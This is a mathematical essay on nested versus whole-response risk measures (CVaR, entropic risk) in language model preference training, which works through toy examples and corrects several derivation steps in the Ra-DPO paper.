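The nested measure can raise each token's chance of harm by a factor of at most 10, from 6% to 60%, so the nested CVaR over two tokens is $1-0.4^2=0.84$. If the chance of harm is $p\le\tau$ at each of $T$ tokens and harm counts only once per response, the nested CVaR is $1-(1-p/\tau)^T$, and the whole-response CVaR is the fraction of harmful responses divided by $\tau$, up to a maximum of 1. In this setting, the nested CVaR is never larger than the whole-response CVaR. For example, with $\tau=0.1$ and a 0.1% chance of harm per token over 100 tokens, about 9.5% of responses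 are harmful, the whole-response CVaR is 0.95, and the nested CVaR is 0.63.

Nesting does not always make a risk measure more conservative, although many people expect it to because it takes tail averages of tail averages. In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian report hearing this expectation from managers and give a counterexample with sixteen equally likely outcomes and a tail fraction of three quarters. The nested CVaR is higher than the static one for one assignment of costs to the outcomes and lower for another.

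They also prove that a nested CVaR with tail fractions $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_T$ never exceeds the whole-response CVaR whose tail fraction is the product $\tau_1\cdots\tau_T$. In the example that counts bad tokens, the product is 1%, and the worst 1% of responses have two bad tokens, so the bound equals the nested value of 2. But for a response of 100 tokens with a tail fraction of 10% at each token, the product is $10^{-100}$, so the bound is useless.

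A nested measure guaranteed to be at least as strict as the whole-response CVaR must become stricter as the text goes on. The tightest such measure uses tail fraction $\tau$ for the first token. After a prefix that the policy writes with probability $q$, the fraction is $1-(1-\tau)/q$, and once $q$ is at or below $1-\tau$, the measure takes the worst case. When harm counts once, the harmless first token has $q=0.94$, so the fraction for the second token falls from 10% to about 4.3%. The nested value rises from 0.84 to 1, matching the whole-response value.

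This guarantee is impractical for a language model. Most prefixes have a probability below 90% after a few tokens, and a language model normally gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability. The worst case is then the worst text that can be written with the vocabulary, so nearly every policy would receive the same score.

Nested measures also depend on when in the response harm is determined. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful and the first token alone determines which ones. Then the whole-response CVaR and the nested CVaR are both 0.1. Now suppose the first token leads to a dangerous topic 10% of the time, and the second token makes a response on that topic harmful 10% of the time. The harm rate is still 1% and the whole-response CVaR is still 0.1, but the nested CVaR is 1, because the dangerous topic fills the worst tenth of outcomes at the first token and harm fills the worst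 tenth at the second. A measure is "law-invariant" if it depends only on the probability distribution of the final cost. Nested CVaR is not, so two models with the same harm rate can have nested CVaRs that differ by a factor of ten.

### Time consistency and memory

The usual argument for nesting is that whole-response CVaR can be time-inconsistent. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, describe the principle behind time consistency as follows: a policy designed at the first stage should not have to change at a later one. Shapiro (2008) gave a more specific version in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, requiring that the best decision at any state not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen.

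Iancu and colleagues state the requirement as a comparison between costs. If one cost is certain to look at least as risky as another at the next step, it should look at least as risky now. In their example of a violation, two coin flips lead to a cost of 100 if they differ and 0 if they match. The risk measure is the higher of two expected costs, one calculated with a 40% chance of heads on both flips and the other with a 60% chance. Before the flips, the measure is 48, so a sure cost of 50 looks worse. After either result of the first flip, the measure is 60, so the sure cost looks better.

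Whole-response CVaR produces similar reversals. Suppose a model writes an answer in two steps. At the first step it makes an error with probability 5%, which costs 10. It can then end the answer in one of two ways. A hedged ending costs 2 for certain. A direct ending costs nothing 90% of the time and 10 the rest of the time, so it is cheaper on average but has a bad tail. The policy may choose differently depending on whether the error occurred, which gives four policies. Their risks at $\tau=0.1$ are:

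| Ending after no error | Ending after an error | Whole-response CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedged | hedged | 7 | 7 |
| hedged | direct | 6.5 | 11 |
| direct | hedged | 11 | 11 |
| direct | direct | 10.5 | 15 |

The policy that hedges unless it has already made an error has the lowest whole-response CVaR. An answer with an error is in the worst tenth whichever ending it gets, so only the ending's average cost matters, and the direct ending has the lower average. An answer without an error can stay out of the worst tenth if it hedges.

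The formula that Shapiro uses shows what information such a policy needs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(C)=\min_r\Big\{r+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-r)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(u)^+$ is $u$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The number $r$ is a threshold, and CVaR penalizes only the cost above it. In the example, the best threshold is 2. After an error, the expected excess over 2 is 10 with the hedged ending and 9 with the direct one. Without an error, it is 0 with the hedged ending and 0.8 with the direct one. To choose an ending, the policy must therefore know the threshold and the cost so far.

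The threshold of 2 is the cost of a hedged answer without an error. That answer is no longer possible after an error, but its cost still determines which ending is best. Shapiro's definition rules out this dependence. If the CVaR were recomputed after the error, it would be 12 for the hedged ending and 20 for the direct one, so the model would switch from its planned direct ending to the hedged one.

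*Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* (2011), which uses another name for CVaR, shows that a static CVaR problem reduces to an ordinary decision process if the state also includes how much of the threshold remains. This addition is needed because the original state, such as a robot's position, may not include the costs already incurred.

This argument carries less weight for language models. The state is the entire text so far, from which a model can in principle compute the costs already incurred. Only the threshold is missing, and it is one number per prompt. A trained model also does not re-optimize its policy in the middle of a response, so it does not depart from the original plan. Shapiro himself points out that people can still carry out a policy that is not time consistent. Whole-response CVaR lacks a convenient recursion for finding the best policy, which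 complicates training but does not affect how the trained model is used.

### Why a nested measure obeys a Bellman equation

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow, so that one can find the best policy by working backwards. For a nested measure with a choice of action $a$ at each state, the equation is

$$V^*(s)=\min_a\,\Phi_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[c(s,a)+V^*(s')\big],$$

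where $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$.

As Shapiro notes, two properties of $\Phi$ are enough for this. Translation invariance means that past losses don't affect the comparison between endings. In the two-step example, an earlier error adds 10 to the risk of both endings, so the comparison is still between 2 for the hedged ending and 10 for the direct one. Monotonicity means that lowering the risk of one continuation never raises the risk of the state before it, so we can solve each state separately and the best ending in each case is part of the best overall policy. Working backwards gives the hedged ending in both cases and a nested risk of $2+0.05\times10/0.1=7$.

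CVaR and the entropic risk measure have both properties. Standard algorithms for decision processes, such as value iteration and policy iteration, have risk-averse versions on this basis. Conversely, Iancu and colleagues cite a central theorem in this literature that every time-consistent risk measure, in their sense, is a composition of one-step measures.

The nested objective is easier to solve but harder to interpret. Shapiro notes that the composed measure is in general difficult to write explicitly, and Iancu and colleagues note that it has no simple relation to the one-step measure it is built from. A safety team can estimate the average of the worst tenth of responses from samples and discuss it, but a nested CVaR of 0.84 has no comparable description in terms of finished responses.

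### Iterated CVaR in reinforcement learning

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study how an agent can learn a good policy for nested CVaR when it does not know the transition probabilities. Hardy and Wirch had defined the measure in 2004, with applications to insurance. Du and colleagues use rewards, so the bad tail is the lower one, and their recursion is

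$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau,\;s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=Q(s,\pi(s)).$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, CVaR becomes the minimum, and the objective becomes the total reward on the worst path with nonzero probability. Du and colleagues call this limit Worst Path RL and give a separate algorithm for it.

In their simulations, every action but one is a gamble that leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The remaining, safer action leads to 0.4 with probability 99.9% and to 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes the mean prefers a gamble, which is worth 0.5 per step on average. At $\tau=0.05$, the nested CVaR per step is 0 for a gamble and 0.39 for the safer action. Their algorithm had much lower regret (the total shortfall against the best policy) than one algorithm designed for the mean and another for exponential utility. But the simulations measured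 regret in nested CVaR, which only their algorithm targets, so the comparison shows that the algorithm works and gives little evidence about whether nested CVaR is the right goal.

Learning this objective can require a lot of data. The upper bound on regret contains the smaller of two factors. The first is $1/\sqrt{\tau^{H-1}}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With $\tau=0.1$, it reaches 100,000 at eleven steps. The second is one over the square root of the probability of reaching the least likely state that any policy can reach. This factor also appears in the lower bound, so a better algorithm could not remove it. It appears there because a rare state can largely determine the nested risk even though the agent hardly ever visits it, and in text almost every long prefix is a rare state.

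*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) extends the theory to problems with too many states to list in a table. It assumes that the transition probabilities belong to a given function class, and it analyzes feedback given as comparisons, as in preference training. It presents itself as the first formal treatment of risk-sensitive RLHF. Its guarantees are about learning, and it doesn't address whether a lower nested CVaR means fewer harmful responses.

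Du and colleagues argue that static CVaR suits finance, where bad outcomes are costly but not fatal, while nested CVaR suits medicine and helicopter control, because it favors actions less likely to reach a catastrophic state. They compare two treatments at $\tau=0.05$, assigning a cost of 1 to death and 0.4 or 0.5 to partial recoveries. The first treatment kills 0.25% of patients and the second 0.01%. They calculate a static CVaR of 0.43 for the first and 0.501 for the second, so minimizing static CVaR selects the deadlier treatment, whereas minimizing nested CVaR selects the safer one.

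The figure of 0.501 is a mistake. It assumes that partial recoveries at cost 0.5 fill nearly all of the worst 5%, but under the second treatment they make up only 1.98% of outcomes. The rest of the worst 5% are full cures, which cost nothing, so the static CVaR is

$$\frac{0.0001\times1+0.0198\times0.5}{0.05}=0.2.$$

Both criteria therefore choose the safer treatment. For the second treatment, the nested CVaR is also 0.2.

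The general claim is also incorrect. The response that reaches a dangerous topic 10% of the time, and then turns harmful in 10% of those cases, has a harm rate of 1% and a nested CVaR of 1 at $\tau=0.1$. A response that turns harmful at the first token 9% of the time and is otherwise safe has a nested CVaR of 0.9. Nested CVaR therefore ranks the second response as safer, although it is harmful nine times as often. Whole-response CVaR ranks the first as safer, at 0.1 against 0.9.

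### Entropic risk

The entropic risk measure avoids this conflict, as long as there is no discounting. To see why, take the inner step of the nested calculation and write $\mathrm{ERM}_k(C\mid s)$ for the entropic risk of the total cost given the text so far. By definition,

$$e^{k\,\mathrm{ERM}_k(C\mid s)}=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{kC}\mid s\big].$$

The outer step averages the left-hand side over the possible values of $s$ and takes the logarithm. Averaging the right-hand side over $s$ gives the overall average of $e^{kC}$, so

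$$\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}_s\Big[e^{k\,\mathrm{ERM}_k(C\mid s)}\Big]=\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{kC}\big]=\mathrm{ERM}_k(C).$$

Each inner logarithm cancels with the next exponential, for any number of tokens. With $k=1$, the entropic risk under both definitions is 0.317 in the example that counts bad tokens and 0.182 in the example that counts harm once.

The entropic risk measure is time consistent and depends only on the distribution of the final cost. The soft value function of Rafailov and colleagues is a nested entropic measure, with rewards in place of costs and $k=1/\beta$. Because it agrees with the whole-response measure, their token-by-token derivation recovers the original DPO loss. A negative $k$ would make the measure risk-averse for rewards, and the nested and whole-response measures would still agree.

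If costs are discounted by a factor $\gamma<1$ per token, a recursion with the same $k$ at every step no longer gives the entropic risk of the total cost. Since $\mathrm{ERM}_k(\gamma X)=\gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{k\gamma}(X)$, the parameter must shrink from $k$ to $k\gamma$, then to $k\gamma^2$, and so on at later tokens.

### The recursion in Ra-DPO

Zhang and colleagues begin with a nested measure of this general kind. In their version,

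$$Q_\pi(s_t,y^t)=R(s_t,y^t)+\Phi_\mu\big(V_\pi(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad V_\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q_\pi(s_t,y^t)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the parameter of the risk measure. The recursion has no discount factor, although their formula for splitting the reward of a response into token rewards has one. The two fit together only if $\gamma=1$.

They give two reasons for not using the recursion directly. Preference data provides no reward for single tokens, and nested measures are not law-invariant, which makes them hard to compute. Their remedy is to define the state as the prompt plus all the text so far, and to include the reward already earned in the value. By translation invariance, the new value equals the old one plus the past reward, so the two are equal at the prompt, where there is no past reward. Because the risk assigned to the prompt is unchanged, this reformulation cannot make the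 measure law-invariant.

Ra-DPO also places $\Phi$ differently from the nested measure defined at the start, where $\Phi$ acts on the draw of the next token. Ra-DPO's recursion uses an ordinary expectation for that draw and applies $\Phi$ to the value of the state that follows. Du and colleagues also place CVaR after the action, which suits a helicopter whose controls sometimes fail, because the next state remains uncertain after the pilot has acted. For a language model, the chosen token determines the next state, which is the text so far plus that token.

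## Where chance enters when the next state is certain

Since the chosen token fixes the next state, the risk measure in Ra-DPO's recursion has no uncertainty to act on.

### The risk measure of a known number

Translation invariance gives $\Phi(c)=\Phi(0)+c$ for any constant $c$. CVaR and the entropic risk measure both have $\Phi(0)=0$, so for them $\Phi(c)=c$. Given the state and the token, $V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ is a constant, and the recursion that Zhang and colleagues print becomes

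$$Q_\pi(s_t,y^t)=R(s_t,y^t)+V_\pi(s_{t+1}),\qquad V_\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_\pi(s_t,y^t)\big].$$

This is TDPO's recursion. The risk parameter $\mu$ has dropped out, so a setting that looks only at the worst 1% of outcomes gives the same values as one that looks at all of them. (The entropic formula in their appendix behaves worse. It turns a constant $c$ into $-c$, so it would flip the sign of all future reward at every token. Presumably nobody intends that.)

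The toy model from the TDPO derivation illustrates the difference. The response A has reward 0, BC has reward 2 and BD has reward $-2$, and the reference model is equally likely to choose either token at each step. Let $\Phi$ be CVaR at a tail fraction of 50%, which is the average over the worse half of outcomes.

In the printed recursion, the value after B is the ordinary average of 2 and $-2$, which is 0, and the value after A is also 0. Applying $\Phi$ to either number changes nothing, so the value of the prompt is 0. If $\Phi$ acts on the choice of token instead, the worse half of outcomes after B is D, so the value after B is $-2$. At the prompt, the worse half is B, so the prompt's value is also $-2$.

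Zhang and colleagues give several inconsistent formulas for the same quantity, and one of them suggests another reading of the printed version. In the rewritten recursion, where the value includes the reward already earned, they apply $\Phi$ to the value of the current text with both $y^t$ and $y^{t+1}$ appended. If $y^{t+1}$ is random, $\Phi$ has a random value to act on, but the recursion then averages over the first token, applies $\Phi$ to the second, averages over the third, and so on. The toy prompt would be worth $-1$. Nothing about text justifies treating odd and even tokens differently, and the proofs don't use this version.

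An expanded formula in the appendix omits the expectation over tokens. It puts the current token's reward outside every $\Phi$ and the rewards of later tokens inside. That makes sense if the policy always picks the same token in a given state, because the current reward is then a known number. The policies in the earlier work the formula comes from do this, but language models sample their tokens.

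### Random transitions in RA-PbRL

That work is by Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*. They study an agent that acts in an uncertain environment and learns from comparisons between pairs of its trajectories, a trajectory being the full sequence of states and actions. Their recursion is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=Q(s,\pi(s)).$$

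The policy $\pi$ is deterministic and the environment draws the next state $s'$ at random, so all of the randomness is in the transition, and $\Phi$ covers all of it. Suppose that in the toy model the agent picks B and the environment then flips a coin between C and D. B has a value of $-2$, as a risk-averse agent would want.

In text generation, by contrast, the transition is certain and the policy is random. Zhang and colleagues kept $\Phi$ on the transition, as in RA-PbRL, and put an expectation over the policy's choices in the second equation, where RA-PbRL has a single known action. The only source of chance is therefore handled by an ordinary average instead of $\Phi$.

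They also took a lemma from RA-PbRL, and most of it still holds. Many splits of the total reward fit the same preference labels, so Zhao and colleagues require a risk measure for preference learning to give the same value for every split. They criticize the 2023 extension of iterated CVaR to human feedback because it first splits the reward, in a way that is probably not unique, and then calculates the risk.

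The solution is to let the policy depend on the whole history and to give the reward only at the end. The lemma states that, if the total reward is a sum of step rewards, this version gives the starting state the same value as the step-by-step recursion. The proof first unrolls the environment into a tree. Exactly one path leads to each node, so the reward earned on the way there is a known constant. The proof then works backwards from the end, using translation invariance at each step to move that constant outside $\Phi$.

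Text prefixes already form a tree, so they need no unrolling. Zeng and colleagues' state was already the full text so far, so the "state augmentation" in Ra-DPO adds nothing to the state and only moves past rewards into the value. Zhang and colleagues say that the augmentation turns the nested recursion into a classical Bellman equation. This is true of the printed version, but the reason is that $\Phi$ acts on a known number there.

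The lemma also holds when $\Phi$ acts on the choice of token. Write $\tilde V$ for the value with past rewards included and $R_{<t}$ for the rewards earned before step $t$. If $\tilde V=V+R_{<t+1}$ holds for every possible next state, then

$$\tilde V(s_t)=\Phi_z\big[V([s_t,z])+R(s_t,z)+R_{<t}\big]=\Phi_z\big[V([s_t,z])+R(s_t,z)\big]+R_{<t}=V(s_t)+R_{<t}.$$

The result is useful for preference training because computing a nested risk measure over tokens requires only the rewards of complete responses. The arbitrary split into token rewards therefore does not affect the measure's value.

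Zhang and colleagues begin their proof of the lemma with $\tilde V(s_t)=\Phi(\dots)$, leaving out the expectation over tokens that their definition contains. The omission makes sense in RA-PbRL, where the policy is deterministic.

RA-PbRL's learning guarantees do not apply to DPO. They assume a finite table of states and actions, and RA-PbRL's smaller experiment has four states, three actions and six steps. The algorithm also chooses which trajectories to generate and then obtains a comparison, while DPO trains on pairs collected in advance.

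### The repair

The risk measure reaches the choice of token in the proof of Theorem 3.6, the result from which Ra-DPO's loss comes. The starting point is a sum of advantages computed for the reference model. In two consecutive lines, Zhang and colleagues write

$$\sum_t\Big(Q(s_t,y^t)-\Phi\big(V(s_t)\big)\Big)=\sum_t\Big(Q(s_t,y^t)-\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(Q(s_t,z)\big)\Big).$$

The paper defines $V(s_t)$ as the mean of $Q(s_t,z)$. On the left-hand side, $\Phi$ acts on this mean and returns it unchanged, because it is a single number. On the right-hand side, $\Phi$ acts on $Q(s_t,z)$, which varies with the token. After B in the toy model, the left-hand baseline is 0 and the right-hand baseline is $-2$. The proof does not justify this step.

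It looks like a slip in adapting the TDPO proof. At the same step, Zeng and colleagues replace $V$ with the mean of $Q$, which is valid because their $V$ is that mean. The Ra-DPO proof then repeats TDPO's remark that averaging over the reference model leaves the constant $\beta\log Z(s_t)$ unchanged. It needs the same fact about $\Phi$, which follows from translation invariance.

Anyone who follows the printed definitions to the end gets the sequential KL and hence the TDPO₁ loss. To get the loss that Zhang and colleagues actually use, the recursion has to be

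$$V(s)=\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[Q(s,z)\big],\qquad Q(s,z)=R(s,z)+V([s,z]),\qquad A(s,z)=Q(s,z)-V(s),$$

with $V=0$ once the response has ended. This is the ordinary nested risk measure, in which $\Phi$ acts on the draw of the next token. The disputed step is now true by definition. The closed form for the optimal policy also survives, because $V(s)$ is the same for every candidate token and cannot affect the choice among them. Substituting that closed form gives

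$$A(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}-\Phi_{z'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z'\mid s)}\Big].$$

The repair changes the justification for the method but not how a model is trained, because the published loss already contains a risk measure over tokens drawn from the reference model. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the safety extension, RSA, which also derives token-level policy updates from nested risk measures. There too, the measure can make a difference only if it acts on the choice of token.

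The repair does change which policy is optimal under the theory. The table gives the exact optimum for the toy model under each set of definitions, with $\beta=1$ and CVaR at 50%. The nested CVaR in the last column applies $\Phi$ to each policy's own choice of tokens.

| Policy | Chance of B | Chance of BD | Mean reward | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 25% | 0 | $-2$ |
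| Printed recursion (same as TDPO) | 50% | 0.9% | 0.96 | 0 |
| Repaired recursion | 12% | 0.2% | 0.23 | 0 |
| DPO | 79% | 1.4% | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Under the repaired recursion, B has a value of $-2$, so the policy mostly avoids it, which makes BD rarer. But that value assumes that the reference model, which chooses D half the time, will write the next token. The new policy would choose D after B less than 2% of the time, so avoiding B mostly prevents an error that the policy would rarely make. Its mean reward is three quarters lower than under the printed recursion, with no gain in nested CVaR.

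DPO is not risk-averse, yet it has the highest nested CVaR because it values B on the assumption that the improved policy will write the rest. The example favors DPO because training can remove nearly all of the danger after B. If the danger remained whatever the model wrote next, avoiding B would make sense.

### A telescoping sum

Between the recursion and the loss, Zhang and colleagues rewrite the Bradley–Terry model so that sums of risk-aware advantages replace the rewards of the two responses. They present this as an equivalence with the "regret preference model", in which people's choices depend on such sums. This step does not add risk aversion to the account of human preferences.

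Take any function $g$ of the text so far, with $g=0$ once the response has ended. Then

$$r(x,y)=g(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(s_t,y^t)+g(s_{t+1})-g(s_t)\Big).$$

The values of $g$ cancel along the response, as the soft values do in the soft Q-learning derivation of DPO, so the right-hand side is the sum of the token rewards. For two responses to the same prompt, $g(x)$ also cancels, and the difference between the two sums equals the difference between the two rewards. Zeng and colleagues use this identity with the ordinary value function as $g$, and Zhang and colleagues use it with the nested one, but it holds equally for an arbitrary function.

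The next table applies three choices of $g$ to the toy model. The last one is arbitrary, with $g=5$ at the prompt and $g=7$ after B.

| Response | Reward | Sum, ordinary value | Sum, nested CVaR | Sum, arbitrary $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | $-5$ |
| BC | 2 | 2 | 4 | $-3$ |
| BD | $-2$ | $-2$ | 0 | $-7$ |

In every column, BC scores 2 higher than A and 4 higher than BD, so the probability that a person prefers BC to A is always 88%. Under this model, a risk-averse person and one who is not would produce the same labels if they gave the finished responses the same rewards.

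(The published version of the identity also mixes two conventions. It adds token rewards to a value that, by definition, already includes them, which would count each reward twice. Either convention works if one sticks to it.)

Risk aversion enters only afterwards, when the closed-form policy replaces $Q$. Setting $g$ to $\Phi$ of $Q$ over the reference model's tokens lets everything be written in terms of the probabilities of two models, whereas an arbitrary $g$ would leave unknown numbers in the sums that can't be obtained from a language model. So $\Phi$ affects how a given reward translates into token probabilities, but not what can be inferred about the reward from the labels.

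### Policy improvement

Zhang and colleagues also carry over TDPO's guarantee, replacing the expected reward with the risk-aware value. If $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi'}[A_\pi(s,z)]\ge0$ at every state, the value of the prompt should be at least as high under the new policy $\pi'$ as under the old policy $\pi$.

The TDPO proof uses the same telescoping sum. The new policy's value is the average reward of the responses it generates. Subtracting the old policy's value leaves the average of the summed advantages along those responses, and each term is nonnegative by assumption. This works because the value is an average over whole responses.

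Zhang and colleagues start by replacing the new policy's risk-aware value with an expectation over the responses it writes, although a nested risk value is not an average over responses. At every token, they then add the token's reward and the value of everything that follows, which counts later rewards many times. Even with this corrected to a plain sum of rewards, the argument shows only that the new policy's *mean* reward is at least the old policy's *nested* value. This result is weak because the old policy itself satisfies it whenever $\Phi$ is risk-averse.

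With the repaired recursion, the lemma is false, and a one-token response gives a counterexample. The old policy produces a safe token with reward 1 98% of the time, a brilliant one with reward 3 1% of the time, and a terrible one with reward 0 1% of the time. Its CVaR at 50% is $0.98$. The new policy produces the brilliant and the terrible token half the time each. Its mean reward is 1.5, so its average advantage is $1.5-0.98=0.52$, and the lemma's condition holds. But the worse half of its outcomes all have reward 0, so its CVaR falls to 0.

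The lemma is true under the printed recursion because it is then TDPO's lemma with extra notation. But that recursion has no risk aversion, so a risk-averse version needs a new guarantee.

One is available. Replace the average in the condition with the risk measure itself, and require $\Phi_{z\sim\pi'}[A_\pi(s,z)]\ge0$ at every state. Work backwards from the end of the response, and suppose the new policy is at least as good at every possible next state. Then

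$$V_{\pi'}(s)=\Phi_{\pi'}\big[R(s,z)+V_{\pi'}([s,z])\big]\ge\Phi_{\pi'}\big[R(s,z)+V_{\pi}([s,z])\big]=V_\pi(s)+\Phi_{\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,z)\big]\ge V_\pi(s).$$

The first inequality uses monotonicity, and the equality after it uses translation invariance. Zhang and colleagues omit monotonicity from the definition in their main text but list it as an assumption when they discuss limitations. In the one-token example, $\Phi_{\pi'}[A_\pi]$ is $-0.98$, so the new policy correctly fails the stricter condition.

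The exact optimum of Ra-DPO's objective meets this stricter condition. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by $e^{Q/\beta}$, which is larger for tokens with higher $Q$, so the chance of drawing a token with $Q$ below any given threshold never rises. CVaR and the entropic risk measure depend only on the distribution of $Q$ and never fall when that distribution shifts upward, so $\Phi$ of $Q$ is at least as high under the new policy as under the reference model. In the toy model, the nested value rises from $-2$ to 0.

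So a guarantee holds for the optimum, though not for the reason the paper gives. A trained network only approximates the optimum, and the guarantee requires the condition to hold at every prefix that could arise, while the training data contains only some of them.

The objective itself still averages over the new policy's choice of token, which is why a reckless policy can score well on it. The obvious remedy is to replace that average with $\Phi$ too, so that the policy maximizes $\Phi_{z\sim\pi}[Q(s,z)]$ minus the KL penalty. For CVaR at tail fraction $\tau$, the solution has the form

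$$\pi(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\eta-Q(s,z))^+}{\tau\beta}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that depends on the prefix. Every token with $Q$ above $\eta$ gets the same multiplier. The log ratio between the two models then no longer reveals how good those tokens are, and DPO depends on reading the reward off that ratio. Full risk aversion at the token level would therefore break the inversion that lets DPO do without a reward model.

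## The sequential risk ratio

In the repaired recursion, Φ acts on the reference model's draw of the next token. A token's advantage is then $\beta$ times its log ratio, minus Φ applied to $\beta$ times the log ratio of a token drawn from the reference model. Summing these advantages along a response gives the response's reward in terms of two language models, and the sequential risk ratio is what Φ contributes to the sum.

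### From the recursion to the formula

Write the log ratio of a candidate token $z$ at position $t$ as

$$X_t(z)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s_t)},\qquad z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

$X_t$ is random because $z$ is a draw from the reference model. Token advantages add up to the reward minus the value of the prompt, so at the optimal policy

$$r(x,y)=V(x)+\beta\,\ell^*(y)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\beta X^*_t(z)\big].$$

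If Φ is the mean, each term of the last sum is $-\beta$ times the forward KL at that position, and the formula becomes TDPO's. For a general Φ, Zhang and colleagues define the sequential risk ratio as

$$S_\theta(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(z\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

and give the preference probability as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta[\ell^*(y_1)-\ell^*(y_2)]-\beta[S^*(y_2)-S^*(y_1)]\big).$$

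In the name "sequential risk ratio", "ratio" refers to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ inside the logarithm, and "risk" refers to Φ. Ra-DPO does not use the risk ratio from epidemiology, which is one group's probability of a bad event divided by another's. The sequential risk ratio replaces TDPO's sequential KL in the second bracket of the loss, which DPO does not have. The first bracket still contains the log-probability ratio that DPO is built on. The new term is inside the sigmoid and enters as a difference between two responses, so Zhang and colleagues' description of their loss as the DPO loss plus the negative sequential risk ratio is only loosely right.

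To calculate CVaR over the upper tail at one position, we rank every token in the vocabulary by $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$, from largest to smallest. We take tokens from the top until their reference probabilities add up to $\tau$, splitting the last token if necessary, and average the log ratios over that group with those probabilities as weights. Because $\tau$ is a share of probability rather than of vocabulary entries, a single token may make up most of the group at a predictable position.

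### A sum with no nesting

The sequential risk ratio adds up one-step risk measures. The term at position 7 uses only the two models' probabilities at that position, whereas a nested measure would also include the risk at position 8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method limits drift even at a low weight $\alpha$ because the term accumulates step-wise risks through nested risk measures, but the formula contains no such accumulation. The only explicitly nested quantity in the reward formula is $V(x)$, which cancels between the two responses, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in DPO.

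The nesting reappears when a policy fits the labels exactly. In the toy model, where the rewards are 0 for A, 2 for BC and $-2$ for BD, BC must score 4 more than BD. The two responses share a prefix, so their risk terms cancel in that difference. With $\beta=1$, the log ratios after B are therefore the same as under TDPO, 0.675 for C and $-3.325$ for D.

BC must also score 2 more than A. With CVaR at 50%, the risk term after B is 3.325, because D is the worse half of the reference model's choices. C's log ratio and the risk term add up to 4, which is 2 more than BC needs, so B's log ratio must be 2 below A's. This puts B at 12%, the optimum of the repaired recursion, and the gap of 2 reflects B's nested value of $-2$. With the plain sum, later risk can therefore affect earlier tokens, but only through the fit to the labels. If the fit is poor, nothing in the term itself makes an early token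 reflect the risk of what follows it.

### The sign step

The derivation ends in $-\Phi(X)$, but the definition of the sequential risk ratio contains $\Phi(-X)$. Between two lines of their proof, Zhang and colleagues invert the ratio inside the log and move the minus sign inside $\Phi$. Zeng and colleagues do the same in the TDPO proof, where it is correct because the mean of $-X$ is minus the mean of $X$.

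Moving the minus sign inside $\Phi$ is wrong for CVaR. After B in the toy model, $X$ is 0.675 for C and $-3.325$ for D. The average of the lower half is $-3.325$, so $-\Phi(X)=3.325$. Negating $X$ first gives $-0.675$ for C and 3.325 for D. The lower half is now C, so $\Phi(-X)=-0.675$. The results differ because negating $X$ reverses the order of its outcomes, so CVaR averages the opposite end of the distribution.

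The main text's own assumption of concavity shows that the error always goes in one direction. Zero is the midpoint of $X$ and $-X$, so concavity and $\Phi(0)=0$ imply

$$\tfrac12\Phi(X)+\tfrac12\Phi(-X)\le\Phi(0)=0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \Phi(-X)\le-\Phi(X).$$

If the two sides are equal for every $X$, Φ is both concave and convex, and therefore linear. A linear Φ that is also monotone and translation invariant is an expectation. So for any risk-averse measure other than an expectation, the published term is never larger than the derived one, and is smaller for at least some distributions.

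The next table shows the policies that fit the toy model's labels exactly under each version of the term. They all choose C 98.2% of the time after B, but differ in how often they choose B.

| Term added to the log ratio | Its value after B | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0 | 79% |
| Sequential KL (TDPO) | 1.325 | 50% |
| $-\Phi(X)$, with Φ the average of the lower half | 3.325 | 12% |
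| $\Phi(-X)$, with the same Φ | $-0.675$ | 88% |

Moving the sign inside makes the fitted policy favor B. The last row is the optimum for someone who values B at 2, based on the better half of its outcomes, and A at its sure reward of 0. The fitted policy is therefore risk-seeking, although the derivation starts from risk aversion.

For a risk-averse Φ on rewards, the term should be

$$S_\theta(y)=-\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\beta X_t(z)\big].$$

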